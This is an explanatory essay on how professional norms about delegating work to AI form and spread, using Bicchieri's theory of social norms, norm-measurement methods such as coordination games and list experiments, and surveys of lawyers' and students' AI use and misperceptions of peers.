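# How norms about acceptable delegation to AI form and spread

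## What makes delegating work to AI acceptable in a profession?

Delegation to AI means giving an AI system all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do and be credited or blamed for. A norm of delegation is a group's shared rule about which tasks its members may give to AI, how carefully they must check the results, and whom they must tell. Lawyers, doctors, researchers and programmers are working out these rules while already using the tools. Philosophers, psychologists and economists who study social norms have terms that can describe this process.

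Many people are currently guessing which uses of AI are acceptable. Sarah Newman, director of art and education at metaLAB at Harvard, takes a wooden box to conferences and invites passers-by to drop in anonymous notes about how they use AI. *Do you have a guilty AI secret?* (Boles, 2026) quotes one that reads "Using AI to write official policy language without necessarily disclosing". Newman says "People don't know what the rules are". The notes are voluntary, so we can't tell from them how common these uses are. But people treat these uses as secrets even though, by Newman's account, there is no shared rule for them to break. Presumably they have some belief about what others would think, and norms consist of such beliefs.

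### Four choices in one memo

Suppose a partner at a law firm asks a junior lawyer for a memo on whether a supplier has sued the firm's client too late. The junior has an AI system that can write the whole memo in a few minutes. She has four things to decide, so whether to "use AI" is too coarse a question.

A lawyer who delegates work to AI has to decide which task to hand over, since finding the relevant cases is a different job from reaching the conclusion. She has to decide how much of the task to delegate, because the AI could draft only the summary of the facts or the whole document. She also has to decide how thoroughly to check the draft. She might read it for sense, or she might open every case it cites and confirm that the case exists and supports the sentence that relies on it. Finally, she has to decide whether to tell the partner or the client that she used AI.

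These choices interact. A partner might be content with a memo that AI drafted entirely, provided the junior had opened every case, but appalled by one that AI had only half drafted and nobody had checked. So two lawyers who both "approve of AI for memos" may approve of quite different conduct.

### Bicchieri's definition of a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm by the beliefs and preferences of the people who follow it. She sets out the account formally in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), and more simply in *Diagnosing Norms*, the first chapter of *Norms in the Wild* (2016).

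Two kinds of belief matter. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others in one's group do, such as the junior's belief that most associates at her firm open the cases their AI drafts cite. A normative expectation is a belief about what those others think one ought to do, such as her belief that they think a lawyer ought to open those cases. Because a normative expectation is a belief about other people's beliefs, it can be wrong, and it can differ from what she herself thinks is right.

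The "others" are her reference group, the people whose conduct and approval matter to her when she makes this decision. Bicchieri calls it a "reference network" because its members may be scattered. The group might include the two partners who will decide on her promotion and a friend at a rival firm, but not the client.

The remaining ingredient is a conditional preference, a willingness to follow the rule that depends on those two expectations. "Preference" here means what she would choose, all things considered, not what she enjoys. Bicchieri gives the example of someone who loves chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it, and so prefers vanilla. Similarly, a junior who hates checking citations can still prefer to check them.

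A rule is a social norm in a group when enough members know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it, provided they believe that most of the group follows it and that most of the group thinks they ought to. In the 2006 version, the second belief has a weaker and a stronger form. Some people conform because they find the others' expectation legitimate, while others conform only if they also think the group might punish or reward them. In that version, a norm can also exist without anyone following it, as when every associate would check if the others did but believes that they don't.

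Whether people know that a rule applies deserves more attention than it usually gets, at least for a new technology. Bicchieri argues in *The Rules We Live By* that people often follow norms without deliberating. They match a new situation to ones they remember, and the match brings a norm to mind. A junior who thinks of AI as a better search engine will probably not wonder whether to disclose that she used it, because people don't normally disclose searches, but if she thinks of it as a ghostwriter, she will wonder immediately. Two colleagues could therefore share every relevant norm and still behave differently because they disagree about what kind of thing AI is.

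Norms also tend to permit a range. *Diagnosing Norms* illustrates this with a model from the psychologist Jay Jackson, which plots how much approval a person earns against how much of something the person does. In Bicchieri's example, a man with ten dollars thinks his friends will call him selfish if he gives a beggar less than four and foolish if he gives more than seven. Approval of delegation could easily follow the same pattern. Some partners might dislike both a junior who hands the legal analysis to AI and one who spends two days typing what AI would have drafted in a morning. When members of a group disagree about the limits of the range, they also disagree about what deserves punishment, and nobody can predict the penalty for stepping outside it.

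### Changing one expectation at a time

The same behaviour can have quite different motives. To tell them apart, we can ask what the junior would do if one of her beliefs changed.

An associate lets AI write her first drafts because it saves her an afternoon. She would carry on even if she learned that no other associate did this, so it is a habit. If most associates do the same for the same private reason, the firm has what Bicchieri calls a custom. Carrying an umbrella in the rain is a custom, because everyone knows that others do it but would do it regardless.

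A junior associate who is unsure whether an AI draft is good enough to build on might use one because the senior associates do and she assumes they know. If she learned that they had gone back to writing their own drafts, she would do the same. Nobody would reproach her for drafting by hand. Her conduct depends only on an empirical expectation, her belief about what the senior associates do, which makes it a descriptive norm in Bicchieri's sense.

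A convention is a descriptive norm in which the expectations are mutual. Suppose the associates put AI-drafted passages in grey type so that the next reader knows which passages to check most carefully. Blue would work just as well, as long as they all used it. A junior who picks a different colour from the rest mostly hurts herself, because colleagues misread her pages. Bicchieri (2014) explains in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that someone who wants to coordinate with others needs no further reason to conform once she knows what they do.

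Checking is different because the associate has a reason to skip it. Opening thirty cases will take the whole evening. She does it anyway because she believes that the other associates do it (an empirical expectation) and that the partners think she ought to (a normative expectation). If her colleagues all checked only out of private fussiness and nobody would mind if she didn't, she would go home. On Bicchieri's account, she would also be unwilling to check if the partners still insisted on it but she learned that her colleagues skipped it. A rule that people follow only when they hold both beliefs is a social norm.

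Bicchieri uses game theory to show what the norm changes. Without it, the associates are in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each does better by shirking whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody shirked. Each junior would most like to skip the checking while her colleagues protect the firm's reputation by doing theirs. The norm reorders her preferences:

| The junior | Her colleagues | Her ranking without the norm | Her ranking if she follows the norm |
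|---|---|---|---|
| skips | check | best | third |
| checks | check | second | best |
| skips | skip | third | second |
| checks | skip | worst | worst |

In the last column her best choice is to do whatever her colleagues do, so it depends on how likely she thinks they are to check. If *q* is that likelihood and the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to her, from best to worst, then checking is worth 3*q* and skipping is worth *q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 − *q*. Checking is worth more when *q* is above one half. The exact figure depends on the invented values (a harsher reproach for skipping while others check would lower it), but any values in the same order produce a threshold, a share of others who must comply before she will. Bicchieri points to laboratory games of this type in which cooperation starts high and drops steeply once some players defect.

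Suppose, though, that the junior would open every case even at a firm where nobody else did, because she thinks it wrong to give a client advice she hasn't verified. Then she is following a personal moral rule, which doesn't depend on what her colleagues do. Bicchieri's test is whether "others did it" works as an excuse. It is a reasonable excuse for not paying dues when nobody else pays, but not for committing an atrocity. If the junior would feel excused because "nobody here checks", then checking is not a moral rule for her.

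Unlike all of these, a written rule has an author and a date. It specifies who must follow it and usually the penalty for breaking it. It can also exist without a matching norm. *The Rules We Live By* opens with a society where bribery is widespread and tolerated, even though the law forbids it and many people personally condemn it.

Whether a written rule works seems to depend on how it changes expectations. When Sweden switched to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, the change went smoothly because nobody wanted to drive on the left once they expected everyone else to drive on the right. Montaigne observed that French laws reserving velvet and gold lace for princes made everyone else want them more. A firm that issues a policy on grey type is in roughly Sweden's position, but a policy on checking is harder to establish because every associate can gain by ignoring it. The firm has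 to persuade each of them that the others won't.

A single practice can be both a custom and a norm. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Norms in the Wild* gives the example of handwashing, which some people do to protect themselves and others do partly because they expect it of one another. Checking AI work is probably similar in most firms, with a few lawyers who would do it regardless and others who do it partly because their colleagues expect it.

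### How far private opinion matters

The evidence Bicchieri relies on suggests that a junior lawyer's own opinion of AI would not be the main influence on whether they delegate work to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites a 1969 study by Warner and DeFleur in which the main influence on whether people discriminated was what they believed society says one should do, ahead of their own opinions. *Diagnosing Norms* reports that in Sudan in 2006, the prevalence of female genital cutting among women was 89.3%, while support for it was 23.7%. Bicchieri notes that the surveys asked women what they themselves thought, not what they believed other women thought, so the figures can't show why the practice continued. For the same reason, a poll of lawyers' opinions of AI would be a poor guide to what lawyers do with it.

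The philosophers Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood argue that beliefs about others are not enough for a norm to exist. In their account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a significant share of the group must actually hold the attitude in question, and a significant share must know this. A rule that everyone privately rejects but believes the others endorse is therefore a norm for Bicchieri but not for them. Her account is more useful for a practice as new as AI delegation, where people may well be wrong about each other's attitudes. Theirs puts more emphasis on how norms make members of a group answerable to one another.

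Psychologists use a different pair of terms, and much of the research on AI use follows them. *Normative inference and ethical conservatism*, by Bicchieri, Čellárová and colleagues, defines a "descriptive norm" as a person's perception of what most people do, and an "injunctive norm" as a person's perception of what most people approve or disapprove of. These correspond only roughly to empirical and normative expectations. First, the psychologists' descriptive norm covers any common behavior, such as carrying umbrellas, whereas Bicchieri's covers only what people do *because* others do it. Second, people can approve of something merely because it is prudent. Colleagues may think the junior ought to learn to use AI for the sake of her career, but they won't punish her if she doesn't, and that kind of "ought" is not a normative expectation.

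The memo thought experiment separated beliefs about what is common from beliefs about what others approve of, but people also infer one from the other. Bicchieri and Kuang (2022) found that people told a good behaviour was common tended to conclude that others approved of it, more readily than they reasoned the other way. For bad behaviours the pattern was mixed. So news that "most lawyers now use AI" may shift beliefs about whether they should, particularly among people who already think well of it. To measure the two beliefs separately, researchers need survey questions and experiments designed for that purpose.

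### What is special about professions

Norms work differently in a profession because its members usually need a licence, and a body that can take the licence away also writes rules of conduct. Members also owe duties to clients or patients who depend on them. So all the kinds of rule above can apply to the junior's memo at once, and they can differ. Her firm's unspoken norm might allow a quick skim of the draft, while her professional code requires competent work and her conscience holds her to a higher standard than either.

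Clients also can't easily judge the work, since someone who could tell whether the memo was sound would have had little need to commission it. That leaves other lawyers to assess her, which is one reason a professional's reference group consists largely of peers.

A lawyer's peers see her memo but not whether she checked the cases it cites. AI widens this gap, because an unchecked draft can look as finished as a checked one. Checking is therefore close to what *The Rules We Live By* calls private behaviour, where people judge how well others comply from the visible consequences. If no invented cases turn up in court filings, lawyers may go on believing that everyone checks. Bicchieri guesses that norms of this kind last longer than others because nobody observes the breaches, but can collapse quickly once the extent of the breaches becomes public. This conjecture fits a profession that learns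 about AI use mainly through scandals.

### Two assumptions in oversight rules

Rules for overseeing AI work commonly require a person to review the output before it takes effect, and they leave that person or an employer responsible for the result.

Human review can provide both judgement and accountability. Reviewers exercise judgement when they have the skill and time to notice what is wrong with the output, and will change or reject it if necessary. Accountability requires an identifiable person who has a duty to explain the outcome and bears the consequences if it is bad. Either can exist without the other. A partner who signs a junior's memo unread is accountable for it without having judged it. A reviewer who works carefully through a shared queue, where decisions are not recorded under anyone's name, exercises judgement but may never have to answer for the results.

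## How can a norm about AI use be measured?

Suppose the law firm wants to find out whether its associates have a norm about checking AI drafts. It could survey them with the question "Do you approve of sending a partner an AI-drafted memo without opening the cases it cites?" If 90% answer no, the firm has learned what they think privately, or at least what they are willing to tell their employer. It still doesn't know whether they have a norm, because it hasn't asked what each associate believes her colleagues do and approve of.

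### Four questions and a bonus

Researchers who follow Bicchieri ask about conduct and opinion separately, and about other people as well as the respondent. For the memo, the questions might be:

1. Last month, did you open every cited case before sending on an AI-drafted memo?
2. Should an associate do so?
3. Out of 100 associates here, how many say that they did?
4. Out of 100 associates here, how many say that one should?

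A survey can ask an employee whether she uses AI for a task, whether she thinks doing so is acceptable (Bicchieri calls this a personal normative belief), what she expects her colleagues do (her empirical expectation), and what she expects they consider acceptable (her normative expectation). Researchers can check her guesses about colleagues against the colleagues' own answers, so they can pay a bonus for accuracy. The bonus gives her a reason to think hard and report what she really expects, even if it is unflattering to the firm.

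Researchers can't pay people for giving an honest opinion, because nobody can check whether it is honest. Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2024), in *Measuring norms*, examine this weakness in a two-step method that Bicchieri and Erte Xiao introduced in 2009, where people first give their own view unpaid and then guess the views of others for money. If people exaggerate how strict they are about AI use in the unpaid step, a colleague who correctly guesses what they privately think will lose the bonus.

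A survey should also cover beliefs about consequences. In slides on measuring norms, Bicchieri (2016) lists these "factual beliefs" alongside personal views and social expectations as influences on what people prefer to do. An associate who thinks AI no longer invents cases may skip the check regardless of what she believes about her colleagues.

Even with all these answers, the firm couldn't tell whether associates' expectations cause their behavior. Associates who check may expect others to check because people tend to assume that others are like themselves. To find out whether the preference for checking is conditional on expectations, researchers have to change an expectation and see whether behavior changes too.

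In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) did part of this with an invented workplace. UK residents imagined that they had just joined a consulting firm and had to write a market analysis, for which they could consult a senior analyst or an AI tool. Depending on the version, they saw either their manager or their colleagues usually consulting one of the two. They then read which option they had picked and that the client disliked the report, and rated their regret on a five-item scale.

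Participants regretted a choice more when it went against the usual practice. They also regretted choosing AI more than choosing the analyst, but the difference shrank when AI was what people at the firm normally used. Whether they had watched the manager or the colleagues made no significant difference. The experiment shows that information about what others do changes how people feel about using AI, but it can't show that they would have chosen differently, because the choice was part of the story.

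### Paying people to match each other

Krupka and Weber introduced a different method, now common in economics, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013). They define a social norm as a shared perception of how appropriate each available action is. To measure it, they describe a situation, list everything the person in it could do, and ask participants to rate each action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. Then they pick one action at random and pay a bonus to everyone who gave it the most common rating.

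The bonus gives a participant who sees nothing wrong with an action, but expects most people to call it "somewhat inappropriate", a financial reason to give that answer. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because participants might have chosen it simply as an easy way to match each other.

The four ratings are coded as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and then averaged. In an invented example, ten associates consider a colleague who lets AI draft the summary of facts in a memo, checks it, and doesn't tell the partner. The associates first give their own opinion and then do the paid matching task.

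| Rating | Score | Own opinion | Paid matching task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very inappropriate | −1 | 1 person | 3 people |
| Somewhat inappropriate | −1/3 | 2 people | 5 people |
| Somewhat appropriate | 1/3 | 5 people | 2 people |
| Very appropriate | 1 | 2 people | 0 people |
| Mean | | 0.20 | −0.40 |

The mean opinion is (−1 − 2/3 + 5/3 + 2) ÷ 10, or 0.20. The mean in the matching task is (−3 − 5/3 + 2/3) ÷ 10, or −0.40. Seven of the ten see nothing wrong with what the colleague did, but eight of the ten expect the others to call it inappropriate. From an approval survey alone, the firm would have concluded that silence was fine, while its associates went on disclosing because they expected disapproval.

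In the example, the five associates who answered "somewhat inappropriate" win the bonus even though they are wrong about their colleagues' opinions, because they only had to match their colleagues' guesses. Their answers would count as wrong under Bicchieri's sequence. The matching task therefore shows what people take the rule to be, but the firm would also need to collect the associates' own opinions to find out whether they are mistaken about the rule.

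Krupka and Weber also warn that the ratings represent a norm only if people broadly agree and use that agreement to match one another's answers. They may not do so for a practice as new as AI drafting. A mean rating of zero could come from ten associates who are nearly neutral, or from five who strongly disapprove and five who strongly approve, so the spread of answers matters as much as the mean.

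The method detected subtle differences in its original test. Krupka and Weber had 199 people rate choices in the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. In the standard version, the divider starts with all $10 and can give some away. In the other version, both players start with $5, and the divider can give or take. An $8 to $2 split in the divider's favor scored −0.44 when the divider had given $2 and −0.67 when the divider had taken $3. The split was the same in both cases, so people were judging the act. Two identical memos could similarly get different ratings if a lawyer wrote one and AI wrote the other.

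The ratings also helped to predict what a separate group did when it played the two versions for real money. They don't seem to depend much on who gives them. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) got similar ratings from dividers, recipients and bystanders in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*.

### What it costs to depart from a norm

To get from ratings to predictions, Krupka and Weber use a utility function, a formula for how much a person values each action:

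*u*(*a*) = *V*(π(*a*)) + γ*N*(*a*)

Here *a* is an action, π(*a*) is the money it brings, and *V* is the value she places on that money. *N*(*a*) is the action's mean rating, between −1 and 1. The weight γ (gamma) is how much she cares about acting appropriately, and is zero for someone who doesn't care. Suppose that checking a memo rates 0.8, skipping the check rates −0.4, and the free evening is worth 1 to her. The ratings differ by 1.2, so she checks if 1.2γ is greater than 1, which means a γ above about 0.83. Across several dictator games, Krupka and Weber estimated that people would give up roughly $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately. The stakes in their own game were $10, so the estimate is a poor guide to what a lawyer would give up.

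Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, set out another version, which they take from the economists Fehr and Schurtenberger:

*u*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − γᵢ(*c*ᵢ − *c*\*)² if *c*ᵢ is below *c*\*, and *u*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ otherwise

The subscript *i* marks the individual. Her material payoff is *x*ᵢ, her level of cooperation is *c*ᵢ, and the level that the norm requires is *c*\*. If she falls short, she incurs a penalty equal to the square of the shortfall multiplied by γᵢ, her concern for the norm. There is no penalty for doing more than the norm requires.

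Squaring keeps the penalty for small breaches low. Suppose the norm is to open all ten cases that a memo cites, each case she skips saves her time worth 2, and her γ is 0.25. Skipping four saves her 8 and carries a penalty of 0.25 × 16, or 4, which leaves a net gain of 4, the most she can get. Skipping all ten would save her 20 but carry a penalty of 25. The formula therefore predicts that small breaches will be common and wholesale neglect uncommon.

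People may not judge breaches as a squared cost implies. In Krupka and Weber's standard game, an equal split scored 0.87, keeping $6 scored 0.14 and keeping everything scored −0.80. The first extra dollar therefore accounted for about 44% of the total fall in approval, compared with 4% under a squared cost. If partners judge checking as those participants judged sharing, the first unopened case would account for much of the fall in their approval.

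### Does the norm change when AI acts for someone?

Niszczota and Antoniou used the matching task to test whether people judge a decision differently when someone has delegated it to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Their two experiments had 2,658 participants after exclusions.

In September 2025, 1,153 people from a representative UK sample rated all eleven whole-pound splits of £10 in a dictator game. About half rated splits made by a person, and the rest rated splits made by a language model on a person's behalf. Participants received £0.75, plus £0.50 if their rating of a randomly chosen split matched the most common rating in their condition.

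In October 2025, 1,505 people from a representative US sample rated how appropriate it was to *reject* different offers in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Both players were people in one condition, while a language model stood in for the proposer in another and for the responder in a third.

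The table shows how much the mean rating changed when a model replaced a person. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing eleven splits at once.

| Amount given or offered | Dividing the money: model as dictator | Rejecting an offer: model as responder | Rejecting an offer: model as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100* | −0.106 | −0.086 |
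| 1 | −0.131* | −0.081 | −0.072 |
| 2 | −0.171* | −0.088 | −0.036 |
| 3 | −0.182* | −0.060 | 0.013 |
| 4 | −0.209* | 0.015 | 0.082 |
| 5 | −0.196* | 0.055 | 0.064 |
| 6 | −0.124* | 0.047 | 0.118* |
| 7 | −0.101* | 0.009 | 0.119* |
| 8 | −0.063 | 0.019 | 0.150* |
| 9 | −0.045 | 0.004 | 0.168* |
| 10 | 0.074 | −0.008 | 0.169* |

In the dictator game, participants rated an equal split as most appropriate whether a person or a model made it. But they rated eight of the eleven splits lower when a model made them. The largest drop, 0.209, is a little under a third of the distance between neighbouring ratings, so these effects are modest. Niszczota and Antoniou also report Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a randomly drawn rating from one group is higher than one from the other, minus the probability that it is lower. It was −0.163 for splits that favoured the dictator and −0.047 for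 those that favoured the recipient, so the model lost more approval for selfish splits than for generous ones.

Niszczota and Antoniou emphasise the disapproval of stingy machines. In the table, though, the rating for the equal split, which is not stingy, fell by almost as much as any other. Part of the drop probably reflects disapproval of handing the decision to a machine at all.

Participants didn't object to a model rejecting offers on someone's behalf. None of the eleven differences was significant, and neither was the overall test. When a model made the offers, participants found it more acceptable to reject its offers of more than half than a person's, but no more acceptable to reject its low offers. The abstract's broader claim that rejecting machines' offers is more appropriate holds only for the generous ones. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that a model that gives away too much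 seems unfair to the person it represents.

People may not act in line with their ratings. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which players were *less* likely to reject high offers from an AI than from a person. That game's repeated rounds might explain the difference, but the result is still a reason not to read the ratings as forecasts of behaviour. The two games are also hard to compare because one sample was British and the other American.

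Unlike much professional work, dividing £10 requires no expertise and involves no draft to check or client to tell. People can agree on the right result and still think less of it when AI produced it, and this finding seems the most likely to carry over to professional work.

### Who should have authority, a person or an AI?

For *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 432 US adults about seven relationships, several of them work-related: fellow workers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, mental health provider and patient, customer and seller, romantic partners, and close friends. Some participants read about two people and others about a person and a superintelligent AI, in a world ten years ahead. They rated how far each party should follow four kinds of norm, including hierarchy. *The need for an empirical research program regarding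 human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) explains hierarchy as unequal authority between the parties.

In nearly all the relationships, participants wanted the person to have at least as much authority as the AI, even when the person would normally be the junior party. For example, they thought a human student should have as much authority as an AI teacher. If lawyers feel the same way, they would expect to make the final decision even when the AI has more legal knowledge.

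But participants said what they themselves thought should happen, so the survey measured personal normative beliefs about an imagined future. A person can hold such a belief while assuming that everyone else defers to the machine.

### Getting people to admit what they do

Bicchieri's sequence starts by asking people about their own conduct, and they may lie about it. If associates hide their use of AI, a colleague who correctly guesses the rate of use will seem to overestimate it. The Hechinger Report raises this possibility about a University of Chicago survey in which students thought AI use was far more common among their peers than those peers reported.

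A list experiment estimates how common a behavior is without requiring anyone to reveal whether they have done it. Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, divided undergraduates into two groups. One group saw six harmless statements, such as "I wear glasses or contact lenses for reading". The other saw the same six plus a seventh about having used AI to cheat on a university assessment in the past 12 months. Students reported only how many statements were true of them. Since the groups should be alike on the harmless statements, the difference between their averages estimates the share who cheated with AI. If the averages were 2.50 and 2.72, for instance, the estimate would be 22%.

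Newton estimated from indirect questioning that 21.9% had cheated, while only 8.9% admitted it when he asked directly. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, had earlier found a similar gap among Vietnamese undergraduates. Newton gives their figures as 23.7% when asked indirectly and 9.6% when asked directly.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise, because differences in how many students wear glasses or prefer winter add noise. Newton's indirect estimate has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, against about 1 for the direct one, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 35%. A single law firm would have too few associates for the method to be much use.

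Randomised response is another indirect technique. In a simple version, each student secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" on heads whatever the truth, and answers honestly on tails. If 60% of students say yes, about 50% do so because the coin landed on heads. The other 10% come from the half who answered honestly, so the true rate is about 20%. Reiter, Jörling and colleagues surveyed 498 students at a European university for *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks*, and Reiter and colleagues (2025) used a technique of this type to estimate unauthorised AI use in examinations. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) puts the indirect estimates, including those from this work and the Vietnamese study, at 20% to 34% of students.

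A much larger US survey produced a lower estimate. Igor Chirikov and colleagues, also using indirect questions, surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities and found that at least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it. The rate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. In an interview with Kapoor for UC Berkeley, Chirikov said these numbers were conservative because students had to recognise that their use broke the rules to be counted.

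Some students don't know whether their use of AI counts as cheating. In Newton's survey, 85% said they knew their university's rules on AI, but 9.4% of those he asked directly said they had used it without knowing whether that was cheating. One student who had AI turn research notes into a first draft called it cheating, while another who had it write an essay plan did not. A question about "cheating" therefore measures how many people broke the rule as each of them understands it. Lawyers would be easier to survey if the sensitive statement described a specific act, such as "I sent on an AI-drafted memo without opening every case".

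Where software records people's work, researchers can study behaviour without asking people about it. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions with a mathematics learning platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to hand over. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. A separate set of placement tests showed a similar but smaller drop, and only when students were unsupervised. Surveys of high school students had found little or no change in dishonest AI use over the years after the release. A law firm could similarly check its research database's log to see whether anyone opened the cited cases, although the log wouldn't show whether that person read the cases or what they thought the rule was.

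### A survey of one profession

*Are they just delegating?* (Albers, Strauß and colleagues, 2026) may be the closest thing to a survey of one profession's AI use. It surveyed 236 teachers and students at German universities. Both groups reported how often they used AI for six tasks, including literature research, writing and coding, and used a slider running from "100% me" to "100% AI" to show how much AI contributed to the result. They then guessed the other group's answers, with a bonus for accuracy. Students put AI's share about 16 points higher than teachers did, and each group's guesses about the other were too high.

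Albers and colleagues report an overestimate of about 26 points on the slider. But they ignored whether each guess was too high or too low, so 26 is the typical size of an error, and the average overestimate may be smaller. A bigger limitation for studying norms is that they didn't ask what anyone approved of. Teachers also guessed only about students, not about other teachers, who are presumably the more important reference group for a lecturer deciding whether to write with AI.

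*A Multi-Method Approach to Identifying Norms and Normative Expectations* (Burks and Krupka, 2011) shows how to measure approval as well. At a large financial services firm, the researchers turned ordinary survey questions about ethical dilemmas at work into paid matching tasks. They could then tell whether leaders and financial advisers disagreed about what was right or had misunderstood each other. Advisers whose own opinions differed from the firm's norms, especially their peers' norms, were more likely to be dissatisfied with their jobs.

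A good survey of lawyers would combine these designs. It would describe a specific case, such as an associate who has AI draft a memo, checks every case it cites and doesn't tell the partner. Researchers would vary one detail at a time to see whether checking the cases or not telling the partner matters more. For each version, lawyers would give their own view and make paid guesses about the views of named groups, with partners and associates treated separately. Researchers would use an indirect question to learn what the lawyers do themselves. They would also ask what lawyers expect to happen to someone who is caught, since some people conform only when they expect a penalty (other experiments measure this by letting people pay to punish AI users). The researchers could then show a random half of the lawyers the real results and see whether their conduct changed.

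No published survey of AI use in a profession seems to do all of this. A survey that did would also need repeating, because the answers go out of date quickly. Chirikov's team collected its data in spring 2024 and published in May 2026, and by then he felt the survey was "from a past life already".

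## Do people misjudge how others use AI and what they approve of?

An associate who thinks most of her colleagues skip the citation check has a reason to skip it too, even if she is wrong. If many associates make the same mistake, checking could die out at a firm where most people do it and want it to continue. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many members of a group are wrong in the same direction about what the others think or privately do.

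The psychologist Floyd Allport described an "illusion of universality of opinions" in 1924, and the term "pluralistic ignorance" appeared in a 1931 book he wrote with his student Daniel Katz. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review by the psychologist Dale Miller, recounts that most of the white fraternity members Katz surveyed said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they consistently voted to keep them out. Those in favour of admitting them believed they were in the minority.

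Miller and Deborah Prentice published the best-known modern example in 1993. They asked Princeton undergraduates to rate, on an 11-point scale, their own comfort with drinking on campus and the average student's. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs classic experiments to test whether AI can simulate the participants, gives samples of 132 and 242 students for two of these surveys. In both, students rated themselves less comfortable than the average student, which can't be true of students on average. Prentice and Miller also surveyed 94 students about a campus ban on beer kegs, and found that those who misjudged the others were less willing to act and felt more alienated.

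Pluralistic ignorance is easy to confuse with the false consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others resemble them. Suppose half of a firm's associates draft with AI. The users guess that 80% of associates do, and the non-users guess 60%. The difference between the two guesses is false consensus, while the overestimate both groups share is pluralistic ignorance.

An associate can misjudge how many colleagues send on unchecked AI drafts (an empirical expectation) or how many think doing so is acceptable (a normative expectation). Correcting one belief doesn't necessarily correct the other, and most research on these beliefs about AI use has measured only one at a time.

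### What students think other students do

Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own and their peers' AI use. About 60% said they used AI, while 90% said their peers did. Ling, Kale and Imas attribute the gap mainly to social desirability bias, the tendency to give survey answers that make one look good.

The gap between two such figures has two parts. If *S* is the share of students who say they use AI, *P* is the share they think use it, and *T* is the true share, then

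*P* − *S* = (*P* − *T*) + (*T* − *S*)

The first bracket is overestimation of peers' use and the second is under-reporting of one's own. When students estimate that 90% of their peers use AI (*P*) but only 60% say they use it themselves (*S*), under-reporting explains the whole gap if the true rate is 90%, overestimation explains it if the true rate is 60%, and each explains half at 75%. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas puts the true rate at about 90%, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on laptops when he walks to the back of his classroom. He also says nobody can be sure without data on what students do on their computers.

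The evidence that students under-report their AI use is weaker than it looks. Ling, Kale and Imas showed the result to a separate group of undergraduates and asked them to explain it. According to KQED's *Is Everyone Using AI?*, the 98 students said that admitting to AI use makes a student look lazy or unable to work independently. But they were guessing at other students' motives, when the question is whether students can judge one another. One student offered the opposite explanation, that a small group of heavy users leads everyone to assume that most students are using AI.

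The gap between the 60% and 90% figures could also arise without anyone lying or being mistaken. KQED reports the 90% as the share of students who believed that *the average student* uses AI, and Imas describes the question as being about "a representative friend". If 60% of students use AI, the typical student does use it, and an honest, well-informed class would unanimously answer yes. The answers about frequency are better evidence that students misreport their own use or misjudge that of others. Students most often said they used AI on zero or one day a week, while their median answer for others was four to five days.

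At Middlebury College in Vermont, students' guesses seem much more accurate. In the winter of 2024–25, Contractor and Reyes (2026, *Generative AI in Higher Education*) asked students what percentage of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. Asking for a percentage avoids the problem with asking about the "average student". The average guess was 64.5%, and 62.0% of the same 474 students said they used AI at least occasionally (a few times a month or more).

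But this close match depends on what "regularly" means. Contractor and Reyes count use a few times a month as regular. In their full sample, 82.7% of students used AI at all during the semester, and about 37% used it at least a few times a week. Students who took "regularly" to mean weekly therefore overestimated their peers' use by more than 25 points, and those who took it to mean "ever" underestimated it by about 18. Individual guesses also varied widely around the average. The Middlebury results show only that students were about right on average under one reasonable reading of the question, not that they judge one another well.

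### The gap is widest for uses that students disapprove of

A general question about "using AI" covers both a student who asks for an explanation of a theorem and one who submits an AI-written essay. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) asked about these tasks separately in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*. Their survey ran from June to September 2026 and included a representative sample of 1,003 US college students. The table gives figures for that sample, as Whitford (2026) reports them in *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*.

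| Use of AI | Say they do it | Say their peers do it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% | −3 |
| Outlining papers or projects | 35% | 50% | 15 |
| Summarising assigned readings | 39% | 60% | 21 |
| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% | 31 |
| Answering problem sets without taking time to understand the answer | 11% | 49% | 38 |
| Pasting AI text into assignments with little editing | 8% | 50% | 42 |

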